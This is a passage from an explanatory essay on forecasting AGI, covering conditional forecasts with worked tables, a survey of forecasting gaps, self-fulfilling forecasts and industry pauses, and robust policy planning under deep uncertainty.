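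Forecasters can learn more from one another by comparing their weights and conditional forecasts than by comparing totals. Suppose three people forecast the same milestone. Each cell gives the figures for a continuing trend, acceleration and a slowdown, in that order.

| Forecaster | Weights | Chances of the milestone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70%, 20%, 10% | 15%, 80%, 3% | 27% |
| Ben | 40%, 50%, 10% | 15%, 80%, 3% | 46% |
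| Cara | 70%, 20%, 10% | 43%, 80%, 3% | 46% |

Ben and Cara seem to agree, but for different reasons. Ben thinks that progress will probably accelerate. Cara agrees with Ana that it probably won't, but thinks that AI needs much less further progress to automate research. Better measurements of the pace of progress could settle Ana's disagreement with Ben. Ana and Cara would have to find out which research tasks AI still can't do, and how quickly that list is shrinking, to settle theirs. If the finding from the worked example came out, Ben's and Cara's forecasts would diverge, with Ben rising to 65% and Cara to 58%.

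Conditional forecasts also make it easier to choose a policy. Sarma and colleagues note that officials who know an event has a 20% chance of happening still know little about whether anything they do would change that chance. Forecasting the event twice, once assuming the government adopts a policy and once assuming it doesn't, would be more useful. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to say whether they disagree about facts, theories or values, since more data can settle only some of these disputes.

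### What forecasters still lack

Sarma and colleagues surveyed methods of forecasting AGI in April 2026. Language models wrote most of the draft, and the researchers directed and checked it. They complain mainly that forecasters have few ways to check whether their methods work.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, and there is no good evidence on how much weight to give AI researchers' forecasts compared with superforecasters'. Small teams build the most influential forecasting models, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce their results or test their assumptions. In climate science, by contrast, many competing groups have checked one another's models for decades.

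Tests also go out of date quickly. In April the survey listed FrontierMath as a test where AI was still well below expert level, but by September that was no longer true. Forecasters also lack good models of how new abilities affect the economy, and they lack early-warning measures that would show a sudden change.

The general movement towards earlier dates seems to be a less robust signal than the survey claims. The survey rates it as highly robust because surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models all show it. But forecasters read one another's work and react to the same new AI models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of methods suggests. The survey also warns that forecasters share social networks and may make the same mistakes.

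Sarma and colleagues recommend building a record through regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They also want independent teams to try to break the leading models, and AI companies to track how much of their research AI is doing. These measures would mostly improve the weights and likelihoods in a forecast like the one above. They admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, much of this work will come too late.

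### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI can affect what it predicts. Optimistic forecasts attract money and researchers, which may speed up progress. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies used it to plan, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

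Alarming forecasts can also encourage companies to slow down, and in 2026 companies showed that they were willing to do so. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as *Path to Astra* describes. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses followed security incidents, so they were not simply reactions to forecasts. But in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and Paul Christiano also called for a pause, according to thezvi.

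The AI Futures Project's own forecast for 2027 assumes no substantial slowdown, so nobody will be able to score it if companies follow this advice. Without that assumption, the forecast would look wrong because people had acted on it.

One solution is to publish three numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, a 10% chance of reaching the milestone if there is a slowdown, and a 60% chance if there isn't. The overall forecast is then 45%. Whatever happens, others can score the forecast of a slowdown and one of the two conditional forecasts. They also need a definition of "substantial", since a two-week pause would hardly affect a forecast for the end of 2028, but a year-long pause might change it a lot.

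Scoring conditional forecasts can still mislead, because companies are more likely to slow down when progress looks dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is close to full automation and that, without a slowdown, the milestone has a 90% chance if it is close and a 10% chance if it is not. If nobody could slow down, the overall chance would be 50%. But if companies slow down in 60% of the cases where automation is close, and never in the others, the milestone happens in 33% of the cases without a slowdown, because most of the dangerous cases are missing. A forecaster who says 50% may look overconfident even if that is the right probability for a world where nobody could slow down. Forecasters should therefore say whether their probability is for the cases in which nobody chooses to slow down, or for what would happen if slowing down were impossible.

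### Acting without an agreed probability

Some planners argue against relying on a single probability when experts disagree this much. They use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people can't agree on how likely the possible futures are, or even on which model to use.

Scenario planning is one response. Sarma and colleagues recommend preparing for plausible futures that would have large consequences and need more preparation than they are getting. Defence planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Another option is to use a range of probabilities and look for a plan that works well across the whole range. Robust decision making goes further by testing plans against many possible futures, often thousands of simulated ones, to find out when each plan fails and to look for one that does tolerably in most of them.

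Suppose a government has three options, with these invented losses in billions of dollars:

| Plan | Trend continues | Progress accelerates | Progress slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare moderately | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Crash programme | 40 | 20 | 40 |

With the original weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, the expected loss is $23.5 billion for waiting, $19.5 billion for moderate preparation and $36 billion for the crash programme. The 27% chance of the milestone would not be enough to calculate these figures, because the losses depend on the regime. Moderate preparation is also the robust choice, because it never costs more than $20 billion above the best plan for the regime that occurs, while waiting can cost up to $80 billion more and the crash programme up to $40 billion more.

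The obvious objection is that these methods still weight the futures implicitly. If the analysts leave acceleration out of the table, they in effect give it a weight of zero, and waiting becomes the best plan. If they add a far-fetched future in which anything short of a crash programme costs an extra trillion dollars, the crash programme has the smallest worst-case regret, even if that future has a one in a billion chance. Calling a scenario "plausible" is also a rough judgement of probability. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that people can justify almost any spending on safety by pointing to an unlikely catastrophe. They note that excessive caution also does harm, for example by producing rules that favour large companies over small ones and by preventing research.

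The objection is right about methods that look only at the worst case, but planners can answer it by calculating which weights would change the decision. In this example, waiting is best if the chance of acceleration is below about 14%, the crash programme is best if it is above about 56%, and moderate preparation is best in between. People who put the chance at 20% and at 44% can therefore choose the same plan without settling their disagreement, while anyone who puts it at 5% can see that they should object because waiting would be better.

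Some actions are useful over an even wider range. Sarma and colleagues include technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems among them. They think security measures should start as soon as a dangerous ability exists, while help for displaced workers can wait for signs of job losses, provided governments have built the programmes beforehand. thezvi applies a similar test to AI safety plans, judging a plan bad if it fails either when the crucial events come in 2027 or when they come later.

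Plans can also include conditions for changing course. Sarma and colleagues suggest that any plan that assumes AGI is far away be reassessed once AI does more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects that take several weeks. They would not make the response automatic, because policy has changed little even though AI has already passed many thresholds that once seemed remarkable. But Chan and colleagues warn that progress during an intelligence explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, so governments need to prepare their responses in advance. In the example, the first finding raises the weight of acceleration to 44%, which still favours moderate preparation. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 71%, and the government should then switch to the crash programme.
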